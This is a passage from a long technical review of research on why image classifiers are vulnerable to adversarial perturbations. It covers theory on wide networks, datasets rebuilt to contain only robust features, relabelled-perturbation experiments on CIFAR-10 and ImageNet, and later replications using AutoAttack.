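$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, y'_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \epsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}$$

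The left-hand part comes from the images and their wrong labels, and the right-hand part from the perturbations. If the new labels are random, the images' contributions largely cancel, while the perturbations add up because each one multiplied by its own label gives the same vector εu. For a test input that is weakly correlated with all N training inputs, each with d numbers, the images contribute at most on the order of d/N and the perturbations on the order of d/√N. With enough data, the perturbations' contribution is larger, and the new network's prediction matches the original's. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training inputs without weakly resembling many others.

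Learning from labels assigned in a fixed order is harder to explain. With two classes, every image gets the opposite label. If the training inputs have length √d and are exactly orthogonal, the new network's weights are (ε√(N/d) − 1) times the original ones, so it gets the original classes right only if ε exceeds √(d/N). But the theorem holds only for ε below about √(d/3N), and in that range the new network would get every class backwards. Kumano and colleagues treat this case in an appendix, with the added assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. Their main theorem therefore does not account for the 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with fixed-order labels and used as their main answer to Goh.

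Image datasets are also far from meeting the orthogonality condition. For inputs of equal length, the condition requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/(3N). Two classes of CIFAR-10 contain 10,000 training images, so the limit is about 1/30,000. Any 10,000 vectors of 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, include a pair whose cosine is at least 0.015 in absolute value, hundreds of times the limit. Kumano and colleagues name this condition and the single hidden layer as their major limitations, and note that perturbation budgets in practice don't shrink as the dataset grows.

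Their experiments with artificial data also affect what "features" means here. They trained one network on random noise with randomly chosen labels, placed perturbations from it on uniform random noise, and trained a second network on the result. With 10,000 noise inputs of 10,000 numbers each, the second network correctly classified 99% of the first network's training data, none of which it had seen. No pattern in the distribution of that data predicts the label, so it has no useful features by the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. The perturbations contained what the first network had memorised. The theorem establishes that the second network will agree with the first, so the second generalises to fresh images only if the first did.

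Networks trained on perturbed noise reached 28% to 33% accuracy on real handwritten digits from MNIST and 26% to 30% on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, where chance is 10%, but stayed at chance on CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that noise may be too unlike natural photographs for a classifier to extract anything useful from it. When the perturbations were added to real CIFAR-10 images with random labels, accuracy reached 77%, or 55% when the attack changed only a few pixels.

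*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't require the perturbations to contain features. In this model, natural images lie on a thin sheet, and the decision boundary runs close to it. With two classes, cats and guacamole, the boundary dips a small distance below the cat images and rises the same distance above the guacamole images. An attack pushes cat images down through the boundary and guacamole images up through it. A new network trained on the shifted images must therefore label points below its boundary "guacamole" and points above it "cat". The original cat images lie above this boundary, so the network classifies them correctly. The vertical direction carries no information about natural images, since they all lie on the sheet. The model doesn't obviously explain why perturbations on pure noise should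 teach a network about handwritten digits, so the MNIST result counts somewhat against it, though the failure on CIFAR-10 noise does not.

### Very wide networks and kernels

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed most of these restrictions. Its theorem holds for any data distribution, perturbation budget and training time, and it uses an ordinary gradient attack. However, it requires an extremely wide hidden layer, whose width must grow with the square of both the input dimension and the training time. In a network that wide, most hidden units are in the same on or off state for a given input at the end of training as at the start, which is called lazy training. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images plus a small remainder, but each image's weight now depends on how similarly the network's units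 respond to it and to the image under attack.

However, the guarantee applies only to some test inputs. Kumano and colleagues write down an explicit approximation to each network's output and require the two approximations to have the same sign and be large enough in magnitude. If they do, the networks agree. The condition therefore assumes part of the conclusion, and one has to check on real data how often the condition holds.

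Lazy networks are also vulnerable for a reason that has little to do with data. Earlier work proved that a single gradient step can fool untrained, wide two-layer networks with random weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends this result to two-layer networks after lazy training. The perturbation needed is small and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the input dimension d grows. So even when a lazy network's perturbations contain class features, part of its vulnerability can come from its random initial weights.

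The kernel account that Tsilivis and Kempe give in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* relies on the same idealisation. Their component functions come from the matrix K of similarities between training inputs. If K has eigenvalues aᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ, the fully trained predictor is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{v_i^\top y}{a_i}\; v_i^\top k(x)$$

where y is the list of training labels and k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input. Each term in the sum is one feature. During training with a squared loss, a term approaches its final value at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so features with large eigenvalues come first.

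The two-coordinate example shows why those early features tend to be robust. If similarity is the inner product, each eigenvalue is proportional to how much the data vary along the corresponding direction. The direction close to coordinate 1 has an eigenvalue more than a hundred times that of the direction close to coordinate 2. Because the data vary so much more along coordinate 1, the network learns it first, and a fixed perturbation is small compared with its natural variation. Using the fragile direction still lowers the loss, so the network eventually learns it too.

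The main limitation of this account is that it assumes a fixed kernel. Training can change how much such a network relies on each feature, but it can't create new ones, whereas the internal features of ordinary networks change a great deal during training.

### Fragility that builds up in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study networks whose hidden weights change during training. They argue that one cause of adversarial examples is that small, dense mixtures accumulate in those weights.

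Such a mixture could do harm. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 1 on the pattern it detects and 0.01 on each of 10,000 other patterns, with all the patterns at right angles to one another. A natural image might contain ten of the other patterns at strength 1 with random signs, which together shift the unit's output by about 0.03. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can add all 10,000 at once, each at strength 0.005 and with the most damaging sign. This shifts the output by 0.5, half of what the unit's own pattern produces. The mixture gives the network no information about the class, so it is a bug in the terms of the hypothesis.

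Allen-Zhu and Li study a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They prove that standard training leaves the network vulnerable to perturbations of a certain size, and that adversarial training makes it robust to every perturbation of that size, even if the attack used in training takes only one gradient step. They describe adversarial training as purifying the hidden weights by removing the mixtures.

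*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar setup. It studies a two-layer convolutional network trained on data constructed to contain a robust feature and a non-robust feature. The paper proves that standard training mostly learns the non-robust feature, and that adversarial examples arise from perturbations that push against it. Adversarial training strengthens the robust feature and suppresses the non-robust one. The paper also reports supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

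Both proofs are consistent with adversarial training working, so its success can't show which mechanism matters more in a real network. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which fits the account based on predictive features slightly better, though limited network capacity could also explain the drop.

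## Datasets rebuilt to contain only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training images to study how much the data contribute to the vulnerability of real image classifiers, which proofs about simplified networks can't show. If standard models are fragile because they use non-robust features, standard training on images without those features should produce a more robust network, even though it doesn't penalise fragility.

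### Rebuilding the images

Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so the researchers couldn't delete the non-robust ones directly. They used an adversarially trained network C as a filter, because adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust features. They took the network's features, F_C, to be the activations of its last hidden layer, which feed the final linear classifier. They wanted a new data distribution in which these features predict the label as well as before and all other features predict nothing:

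$$\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{D}_R}[\,y\, f(x)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{D}[\,y\, f(x)\,]\ \text{ for each } f \text{ in } F_C, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{D}_R}[\,y\, f(x)\,] = 0\ \text{ for every other } f$$

If g(x) is the list of last-layer activations for image x, the procedure for CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

1. Take a training image x with its label y, say a dog. This is the target.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, say a ship. This is the starting point.
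3. Change the starting image by gradient descent to shrink the distance ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ between its activations and the target's. Take 1,000 steps of L2 length 0.1, and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.
4. Store the result x_r with the target's label, "dog".
5. Repeat for every training image, then train a new network on the results with standard training.

Unlike an attack, this procedure has no perturbation budget, so the starting image of a ship can change as much as the matching requires. The rebuilt images resemble their targets in content.

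The starting image matters because the procedure only controls the features in F_C. If it started from the target, the distance would already be zero and the image would keep all its non-robust features. If the target were a dog and the procedure started from another dog, the faint patterns typical of dogs would survive and still predict "dog". A random starting image leaves behind patterns from an arbitrary class, which on average don't predict the new label. This works only if the optimisation doesn't change features outside F_C. Ilyas and colleagues state this as an assumption because they couldn't access those features to check it.

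The two-coordinate example from earlier shows the ideal outcome. If the robust model uses only coordinate 1, the large-scale one, a rebuilt input has the target's value in coordinate 1 and a random input's value in coordinate 2, so coordinate 2 no longer predicts the class. Standard training then gives coordinate 2 no weight, and the classifier is 84% accurate on unmodified inputs and 76% accurate under an L2 attack of size 0.285. Standard training on the original data gives 92% and 27%.

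### Results on CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues tested every network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. They also built versions of the dataset starting from Gaussian noise, which took 10,000 steps per image, and a control version that used a standard network as the filter.

| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
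| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with robust model, from images | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with robust model, from noise | Standard | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Rebuilt with standard model, from images | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with standard model, from noise | Standard | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

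Standard training on the robustified dataset closes a little over half of the gap in robust accuracy between standard and adversarial training at ε = 0.25, and a little under a third of it at ε = 0.5. Accuracy on ordinary images is about ten points lower than with standard training on the original dataset.

The control rules out the rebuilding process itself as the source of robustness, for instance through smoothing the images, because the same procedure with a standard network as the filter produces almost none. The control images also look more like their starting images than their targets, so a person would see, for example, a ship labelled "dog". A network trained on them still reaches 87.68% accuracy on ordinary photographs, which Engstrom and colleagues cite as a clear case of a model learning from information that means nothing to people. The version built from noise does much worse,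 which Ilyas and colleagues tentatively attribute to its images being too unlike real ones.

The rebuilt images might work by encoding the weights of the network that filtered them. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests this by training networks of other architectures on both datasets, and reports the same results. Images that only encoded one network's weights should be of little use to a network with a different architecture.

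The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained network used to filter its data. At ε = 0.25 it correctly classifies 77.33% of attacked images from the rebuilt training set, 62.49% from a test set rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% from the real test set. The drop of about 15 points between the two rebuilt sets is a failure to generalise, and the further drop of about 14 points comes from the move to natural photographs. Even on its own training images, the new network is less robust than the adversarially trained network is on photographs it has never seen, where that network's accuracy under attack is 82.48%.

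### Stronger attacks

To check these figures, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD with up to 2,500 steps, adding steps until accuracy stopped falling. They also ran 1,000 steps with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's loss, and searched over step sizes for both attacks. Neither attack lowered accuracy by more than 2%, and both levelled off at 48.27% for ε = 0.25. However, these attacks follow the model's gradient, so they can fail if the gradient is misleading.

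AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, guards against this by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, one that uses cross-entropy loss and one that pushes inputs toward particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that make the model perform worse.

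Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four networks on the robustified dataset released with the original paper. They used perturbation budgets of 64/255 and 128/255, almost exactly the 0.25 and 0.5 of the original experiment.

| Network | Standard accuracy | 20-step PGD, L2 ε = 128/255 | AutoAttack, L2 ε = 128/255 | AutoAttack, L2 ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
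| Simple CNN (three convolutional layers) | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% |
| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% |

PGD barely affects the simple CNN, while AutoAttack fools it on nearly every image. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy loss leaves the network with 60.02% accuracy, and its Square attack leaves it with 0.07%. Square doesn't use gradients, so it shouldn't beat PGD by this much unless the network's gradients are uninformative.

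Tsilivis and colleagues trace the problem to overconfidence. For class scores z, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its slope with respect to the correct class's score is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability the network gives to that class. If the correct class leads a single rival by 20, the slope is about two billionths. The attack has almost nothing to follow, even if a small change to the image could wipe out the lead. During training, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on the test images that the network classified correctly and grew on those it got wrong. In an adversarially trained network, the loss fell on both groups. Researchers had seen this failure, known as obfuscated gradients, in defences that added random or non-differentiable parts to a network. Here it came from the training images alone.

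The collapse doesn't quite refute the original measurement. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares raw class scores, so an attack using it should still work on an overconfident network, and the 2019 check with that loss found no collapse. Training also differed. The original experiment used data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting training images, but Tsilivis and colleagues did not. They also trained three of their four networks for 2,000 passes through the data.

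*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of augmentation by training a smaller network, ResNet-18, for 50 passes over an L2 robustified dataset and testing it with AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, L∞ ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
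| Shifts | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and shifts | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, shifts and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

The network trained with ordinary augmentation keeps about 19% accuracy at ε = 0.5 under AutoAttack, close to the 21.85% originally measured with PGD on a larger network, so most of the robustness first reported at this budget is probably real. Augmentation doesn't explain all of the difference between the two later studies, since the network trained without it still reached 8.24%, compared with 0.19% for the ResNet20. Longer training may have made the earlier networks more overconfident, but neither experiment isolates the effect of training length.

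Li and colleagues nevertheless consider this robustness too limited to support the original claim. It is far below that of adversarially trained networks, and encoders trained on the rebuilt images without labels gained almost none. They conclude that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability. But changing the images has some effect, since a network trained on ordinary images has essentially no accuracy under the same attack.

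### Why so much vulnerability remains

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and found that the rebuilt images gave almost no protection at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. This test is much harsher than the original, because moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 length of 1.74, about seven times the 0.25 at which the original network scored 48%.

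They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images. Their evidence is the score they use to tell features from bugs. The construction gives two reasons to expect non-robust features to remain. Gradient descent on the activations may alter features outside F_C, contrary to the method's assumption. The filtering network also isn't fully robust, since its accuracy falls by 20 points under attack at ε = 0.5, so some of the activations the procedure copies must be fragile.

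If this explanation is right, the remaining vulnerability fits the hypothesis, because the new network is again using fragile patterns that predict the label. But some of the vulnerability could come from bugs. The drop from 77% on rebuilt training images to 62% on rebuilt test images looks like overfitting, which Engstrom and colleagues accept as a cause of adversarial examples. Prach and Lampert found that robust classifiers need far more data, which would also lead to a drop like this, since rebuilding the images adds no new ones.

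### What the experiment supports

Engstrom and colleagues use the robustified dataset as a counterexample to explanations that blame adversarial examples on part of the usual training recipe, such as stochastic gradient descent, the ResNet architecture, batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training) or having more weights than training images. If any of these always produced a vulnerable model, whatever the data, a network trained with all of them on the rebuilt images would be vulnerable too. They also cite Nakkiran's dataset of nearly black and nearly white squares, because standard networks trained on it stay robust unless the labels are noisy or the network overfits.

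The AutoAttack results weaken the counterexample. A network trained on the rebuilt images is still vulnerable on most inputs at ε = 0.5, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large contribution from the training recipe. It does show that, with the same recipe, the contents of the dataset affect how vulnerable the network is. The control strengthens this conclusion, since the two rebuilt datasets differ only in the network that filtered them.

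The experiment still depends on a robust model, because every rebuilt image comes from an adversarially trained network. The attacker's budget during that training determines which features survive, so the data reflect a human choice of what counts as a small change. The quality of the network also affects the models trained on its images. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) compares images rebuilt with two adversarially trained networks, one of which had learned from an additional dataset. Standard training on that network's images gave the more accurate and more robust model. An engineer who already has the adversarially trained network would do better to use it directly, so the rebuilt images matter as evidence about the source of vulnerability.

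### Robustness from data without a robust filter

Tsilivis and colleagues re-examined the robustified dataset because their own attempt had failed in the same way. Their method, adv-KIP, optimises the training images directly and has no adversarially trained network as a starting point. It relies on the kernel approximation to very wide networks, where one formula gives the predictions of a fully trained model. This lets the researchers calculate how each pixel of the training set affects the final predictions, without training a network each time. They adjust the training images X_S and labels Y_S to minimise

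$$\big\| Y_T - K(\tilde{X}_T, X_S)\, K(X_S, X_S)^{-1}\, Y_S \big\|_2$$

Here K holds the similarities between images, Y_T holds the correct labels for a second sample of images, and X̃_T is that sample after a PGD attack on the current model. The expression after the minus sign is the model's prediction on the attacked images. Each round runs a new attack and then updates the training set to counter it.

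The early results for adv-KIP overstated its robustness because its images train networks to mask their gradients, which is enough to defeat the attack used to build the images. A simple CNN trained normally on adv-KIP's version of CIFAR-10 had 72.10% standard accuracy and 67.03% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at L∞ 8/255, compared with 58.07% and 31.49% for the same network trained adversarially. The apparent doubling of robustness, along with higher standard accuracy, was itself a reason for suspicion. Under AutoAttack, the adv-KIP network's accuracy fell to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained network's fell only to 26.18%. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 0.00% and 88.77%.

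Later work mostly belongs to dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a small number of synthetic images. Compression alone might remove fragile details, but the evidence conflicts. Tsilivis and colleagues tested KIP, the distillation method on which they based adv-KIP, and found that its images gave no useful robustness even against a single-step attack. *DD-RobustBench* (2024), a benchmark of newer distillation methods, reports that models trained on distilled images are more robust than models trained on the originals, and that smaller distilled sets give more robustness. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, still describes adversarial robustness as relatively underexplored.

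Other researchers deliberately build robustness into the distilled images. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) penalise the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as an image changes. When curvature is low, a small perturbation can't raise the loss much more than the gradient at the original image predicts. They report better accuracy and robustness than standard adversarial training, with much less computation. Of these methods, theirs comes closest to achieving robustness without an adversary, although the penalty still favours models whose outputs change little under small perturbations.

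*Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that gives robustness "without explicit adversarial training", though this is true only for the final user. The researchers first train networks adversarially and record how their weights change, then optimise a small set of images so that ordinary training on them follows a similar path. The 2019 dataset also depended on adversarial training that someone else had done in advance.

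Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, also use attacks while creating the images. For each synthetic image they estimate the robust margin, the smallest lead that the correct class keeps over its nearest rival under any permitted perturbation:

$$\underline{m}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big(f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta)\Big)$$

A negative margin means that some perturbation fools the model. The method works first on the images with the smallest margins, and a second term in the loss pushes the classes apart in the network's representation. Across six attacks on datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet subsets, they report robust accuracy 2.8% higher on average than earlier robust distillation methods. They also warn that results in this area are sensitive to the attack budget and the test method, as the different scores for the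 2019 dataset illustrate.

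## Training on images relabelled to match their perturbations

Standard networks became somewhat harder to fool when trained on images rebuilt to remove fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets in which only the fragile patterns predict the right class, then tested whether a network trained on them could recognise ordinary photographs. Most of the argument over the hypothesis concerns this experiment.

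### Building the relabelled datasets

The procedure needs a source network, which in the original experiment was a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained in the standard way on the original images. For CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

1. Take a training image x with its label y, say a dog.
2. Pick a target class t, say "frog".
3. Run targeted PGD towards "frog" on the source network, with 100 steps of L2 length 0.1 and a budget of 0.5.
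4. Store the perturbed image with the label "frog".
5. Repeat for every training image, then train a new network from scratch on the stored images with standard training.
6. Test the new network on the ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The perturbed image approximately solves

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon} L_C(x', t)$$

where L_C is the loss of the source network. The 100 steps can cover a total distance of 10, twenty times the budget, so the attack has plenty of room to search for the point where the source network is most confident in "frog". On Restricted ImageNet the budget is 3, with the same number and length of steps.

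Though nearly all the stored images look mislabelled to a person, each label matches the image's perturbation, so a network can fit the labels by using the perturbations. Adversarial training also uses perturbed images, but it keeps their correct labels, which teaches a network to ignore the perturbations.

### Random and fixed targets

For the random-target dataset (D_rand), the researchers draw t with equal probability from all the classes, including the original, so about one in ten CIFAR-10 dogs keeps the label "dog". Those correct labels don't help, because a ship is just as likely to be labelled "dog", so what a person sees in an image is independent of its new label. Some later versions, including the one in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), exclude the original class. A dog is then never labelled "dog", and the visible content counts slightly against the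 right answer.

For the fixed-target dataset (D_det), t is the next class in the dataset's numbering, (y + 1) mod C, where C is the number of classes. In CIFAR-10, every dog becomes a "frog", every frog a "horse", and every truck, the last class, an "airplane". The visible content predicts the new label perfectly, but the label is wrong. A network that learned these shifted labels from the visible shapes, answering "frog" for dogs, would fit the training set but misclassify almost every ordinary test image.

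In the terms of the formal definitions, with y now standing for the new label, the researchers aimed for

$$\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{D}_{rand}}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \;\begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on } D \\ \approx 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{D}_{det}}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \;\begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on } D \\ < 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful on } D \end{cases}$$

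A feature that is useless on the original data may have any correlation with the labels in D_det, but whatever the new network learns about it can't help on the test set.

The two-coordinate example illustrates the effect of fixed targets. The standard classifier gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 10, so an L2 attack of size 0.5 moves an input by only 0.05 in coordinate 1, the large-scale one, and by 0.50 in coordinate 2. Inputs from class +1, relabelled −1, then average 0.95 in coordinate 1 and −0.40 in coordinate 2. The best classifier for the relabelled data has weights of about −0.95 and 39.8. Its weight on coordinate 1 has the wrong sign for unmodified inputs, but the much larger weight on coordinate 2 has the right sign, and the classifier labels 77% of these inputs correctly. Using coordinate 2 alone would give 84%.

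Something similar to the seven-point loss happens with real images. A relabelled training picture might have the shape of a dog and the faint patterns of a frog, so the network learns to associate both with the label "frog". In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the shape then pushes the network towards "frog" while the faint patterns push it towards "dog". Test accuracy depends on which the network relies on more, so it probably understates how much information the perturbations contain about the classes.

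### Accuracy on ordinary images

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are the same size. Chance is harder to define on Restricted ImageNet, because "dog" covers 118 of the 203 original classes. If the test images keep those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%, which is close to the fixed-target result of 64.4%.

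However, the training labels wouldn't teach a network to do this. Ilyas and colleagues list the class "cat" right after "dog", so "cat" would be by far the most common label in the fixed-target dataset. A network that always answered "cat" would score about 2% on the ordinary test images. In the random-target dataset, no label is more common than any other. Both results therefore depend on some information from the images, but the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

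The random targets do better by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and by 24 points on Restricted ImageNet. Part of the gap must come from the misleading shapes in the fixed-target images. Another part may come from robust features, because a perturbation can nudge one slightly towards the random target and give it a small correlation with the new label. Engstrom and colleagues say this possibility was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target dataset, where a small nudge can't overcome the strong correlation in the wrong direction. The 43.7% from fixed targets is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the 63.3% from random targets.

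### Repeating the procedure with a robust source network

Attacking, relabelling and retraining might produce some accuracy whatever the perturbations contain. To check, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a source network adversarially trained against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, the same limit as the attack. The attack therefore seldom changes the network's prediction and adds few non-robust features of the target class.

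They also tested the fixed-target networks on a copy of the test set with every label replaced by the next class. A network that had learned to match shapes with the shifted labels would do well on this version.

| Training images | Source network | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-target | Standard | 63.3% | – |
| Random-target | Robust | 25.2% | – |
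| Fixed-target | Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Fixed-target | Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the source network is robust, a network trained on the fixed-target images learns the shifted labels. It gives the next class on 65.5% of test images and the true class on only 5.8%, which is worse than guessing. The same happens in the two-coordinate example. If the source classifier used only coordinate 1, an attack of 0.5 would lower that coordinate's average for class +1 inputs from 1 to 0.5 and leave coordinate 2 unchanged. Both coordinates would still indicate the original class, so a classifier trained on the new labels would be right on only 9% of unmodified inputs.

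This control gives a stricter baseline than chance for the fixed-target result. A network that finds no useful non-robust features in the perturbations should score around 6%, because it learns to match shapes to the wrong labels. The network trained with the standard source scored 43.7%.

The 25.2% for random targets is still well above chance. The robust source network isn't fully robust at this budget, so some of the perturbations must change patterns that it uses. Small changes to robust features could also contribute. The control therefore shows that most of the random-target accuracy depends on the choice of source network, but not that all of the remaining 38 points come from non-robust features.

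Engstrom and colleagues use the shifted-label test to determine whether the new network relies more on robust or non-robust features. When the source was a standard network, the new network predicted the true class on 43.7% of test images, the next class on 16.2% and some other class on 40.1%. They conclude that the new network relies more on the non-robust features, even though both kinds fit the training labels.

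This may overstate how strongly networks trained on ordinary images favour non-robust features, because the attack makes those features stronger than they naturally are. In the two-coordinate example, coordinate 2 averages 0.1 in its own class on natural data but 0.40 in the relabelled data, so training on the relabelled data encourages more reliance on it. The same probably applies to images, since PGD moves each one towards the point where the source network is most confident.

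### No valid validation set

Researchers normally hold back some training images to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. This doesn't work with the relabelled dataset, because the held-back images have been altered and relabelled in the same way as the rest, so accuracy on them doesn't predict accuracy on unaltered photographs. In the fixed-target case, a network that had learned only to match shapes to the shifted labels could score very well on held-back images and fail almost completely on the test set.

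Ilyas and colleagues therefore had no sound way to decide when to stop training, so they reported accuracy at the last iteration. Choosing the best iteration would have required looking at the test set. It would also have raised the reported accuracy for the robust source network, whose test accuracy fell as training went on.

Choosing training settings can bias a result, as choosing when to stop can. Ilyas and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of settings: three learning rates and two batch sizes, each with or without a drop in the learning rate and with or without data augmentation. The settings they chose differ between the datasets. For CIFAR-10, they used a learning rate of 0.01 with augmentation for random targets, and 0.1 without augmentation for fixed targets. If a search like this uses the test set to compare combinations, the best score will be somewhat too high.

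As a check, the researchers tested both networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected for the same ten classes. Its images differ slightly in distribution from the original test set. The random-target network scored 55%, about eight points lower than on the original test set, and the fixed-target network scored 44%, with no drop. Tuning to the original test set might explain some of the random-target network's drop. Recht and colleagues had found that, for many published networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is linearly related to accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both networks scored higher than that relationship predicts.

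### Replications on other data, networks and attacks

Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in 2026 with a ResNet-50, using the same rule for fixed targets. Networks trained on random-target images reached 62.0% accuracy on ordinary test images, almost the same as the original 63.3%. Fixed targets gave 33.4%, about ten points below the original 43.7%. Data augmentation may explain some of the gap. Their usual training recipe includes random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used no augmentation for fixed targets on CIFAR-10. These changes could damage a faint pattern more than the shape of an animal, which would make the network rely more on the misleading shapes. The 33.4% is still far above the 5.8% in the original control, which used a robust source network.

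Crawford and colleagues also ran their random-target test with perturbations designed not to affect other networks. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 62.0% to 11.3%, about the level of guessing. Nakkiran, who devised this kind of perturbation, had found the same effect in his own version of the experiment. A network therefore doesn't learn about real classes from mislabelled images with small perturbations unless the perturbations have the right content.

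Accuracy varies widely across datasets. Kumano and colleagues, who call the method "perturbation learning", report 92% on MNIST and 54% on Fashion-MNIST. Their 77% on CIFAR-10 is well above the original 63.3%, but the experiments used different attacks and training, so we can learn little about the dataset from the comparison. Accuracy also depends on the network that learns from the images. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures, including a VGG-16 and an Inception-v3, on fixed-target images from a ResNet-50, and test accuracy ranged from about 25% to 50%.

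The source network also affects the result. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* repeated the full random-target experiment eight times with each of a range of source networks. It related the new networks' test accuracy to the thickness of the source's decision boundary, which is roughly how far an input must move for the network to go from confidence in one class to confidence in another. The paper's explanation is that attacks on a network with a thick boundary produce perturbations that are closer to random and less connected to the data distribution, so the relabelled images carry fewer non-robust features. If so, the accuracy depends on the particular combination of source network, attack and new network, and doesn't measure how much non-robust information CIFAR-10 contains.

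*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also looked for non-robust features in the perturbations produced during adversarial training. These differ from the original ones because the network under attack is already becoming robust and the attack has no chosen target class. The paper built a relabelled dataset from such examples, continued standard training on it from a checkpoint of the adversarially trained network, and measured accuracy on natural images. It concluded that the examples contain non-robust features. This is weaker evidence than training from scratch, because the checkpoint can already classify natural images, and some of the later accuracy may come from the earlier adversarial training. The conclusion fits the 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got from their robust source network.

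### From the result to the hypothesis

The inference starts from the claim that a network can't learn the correct classes from the visible content of the relabelled images. This is nearly true of the random-target dataset, although the perturbations also change robust features slightly. In their earlier analysis of perturbation learning, Kumano and colleagues note that a frog image labelled "horse" might also have a horse in the background. With random labels, such an image would be labelled "horse" no more often than any other frog image, so these coincidences shouldn't matter on average. The claim holds more strongly for the fixed-target dataset, because a network that learns from the shapes there learns wrong answers.

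If the visible content can't teach a network the correct classes, the information must come from the perturbations. In World 1, perturbations only exploit bugs in the source network, so a new network trained on random targets would score about 10% on ordinary test images. One trained on fixed targets would learn to link the visible shapes to the wrong classes and score below 10%. The networks scored 63.3% and 43.7% respectively, so at least some of the perturbations must change patterns that also vary with the class in natural photographs.

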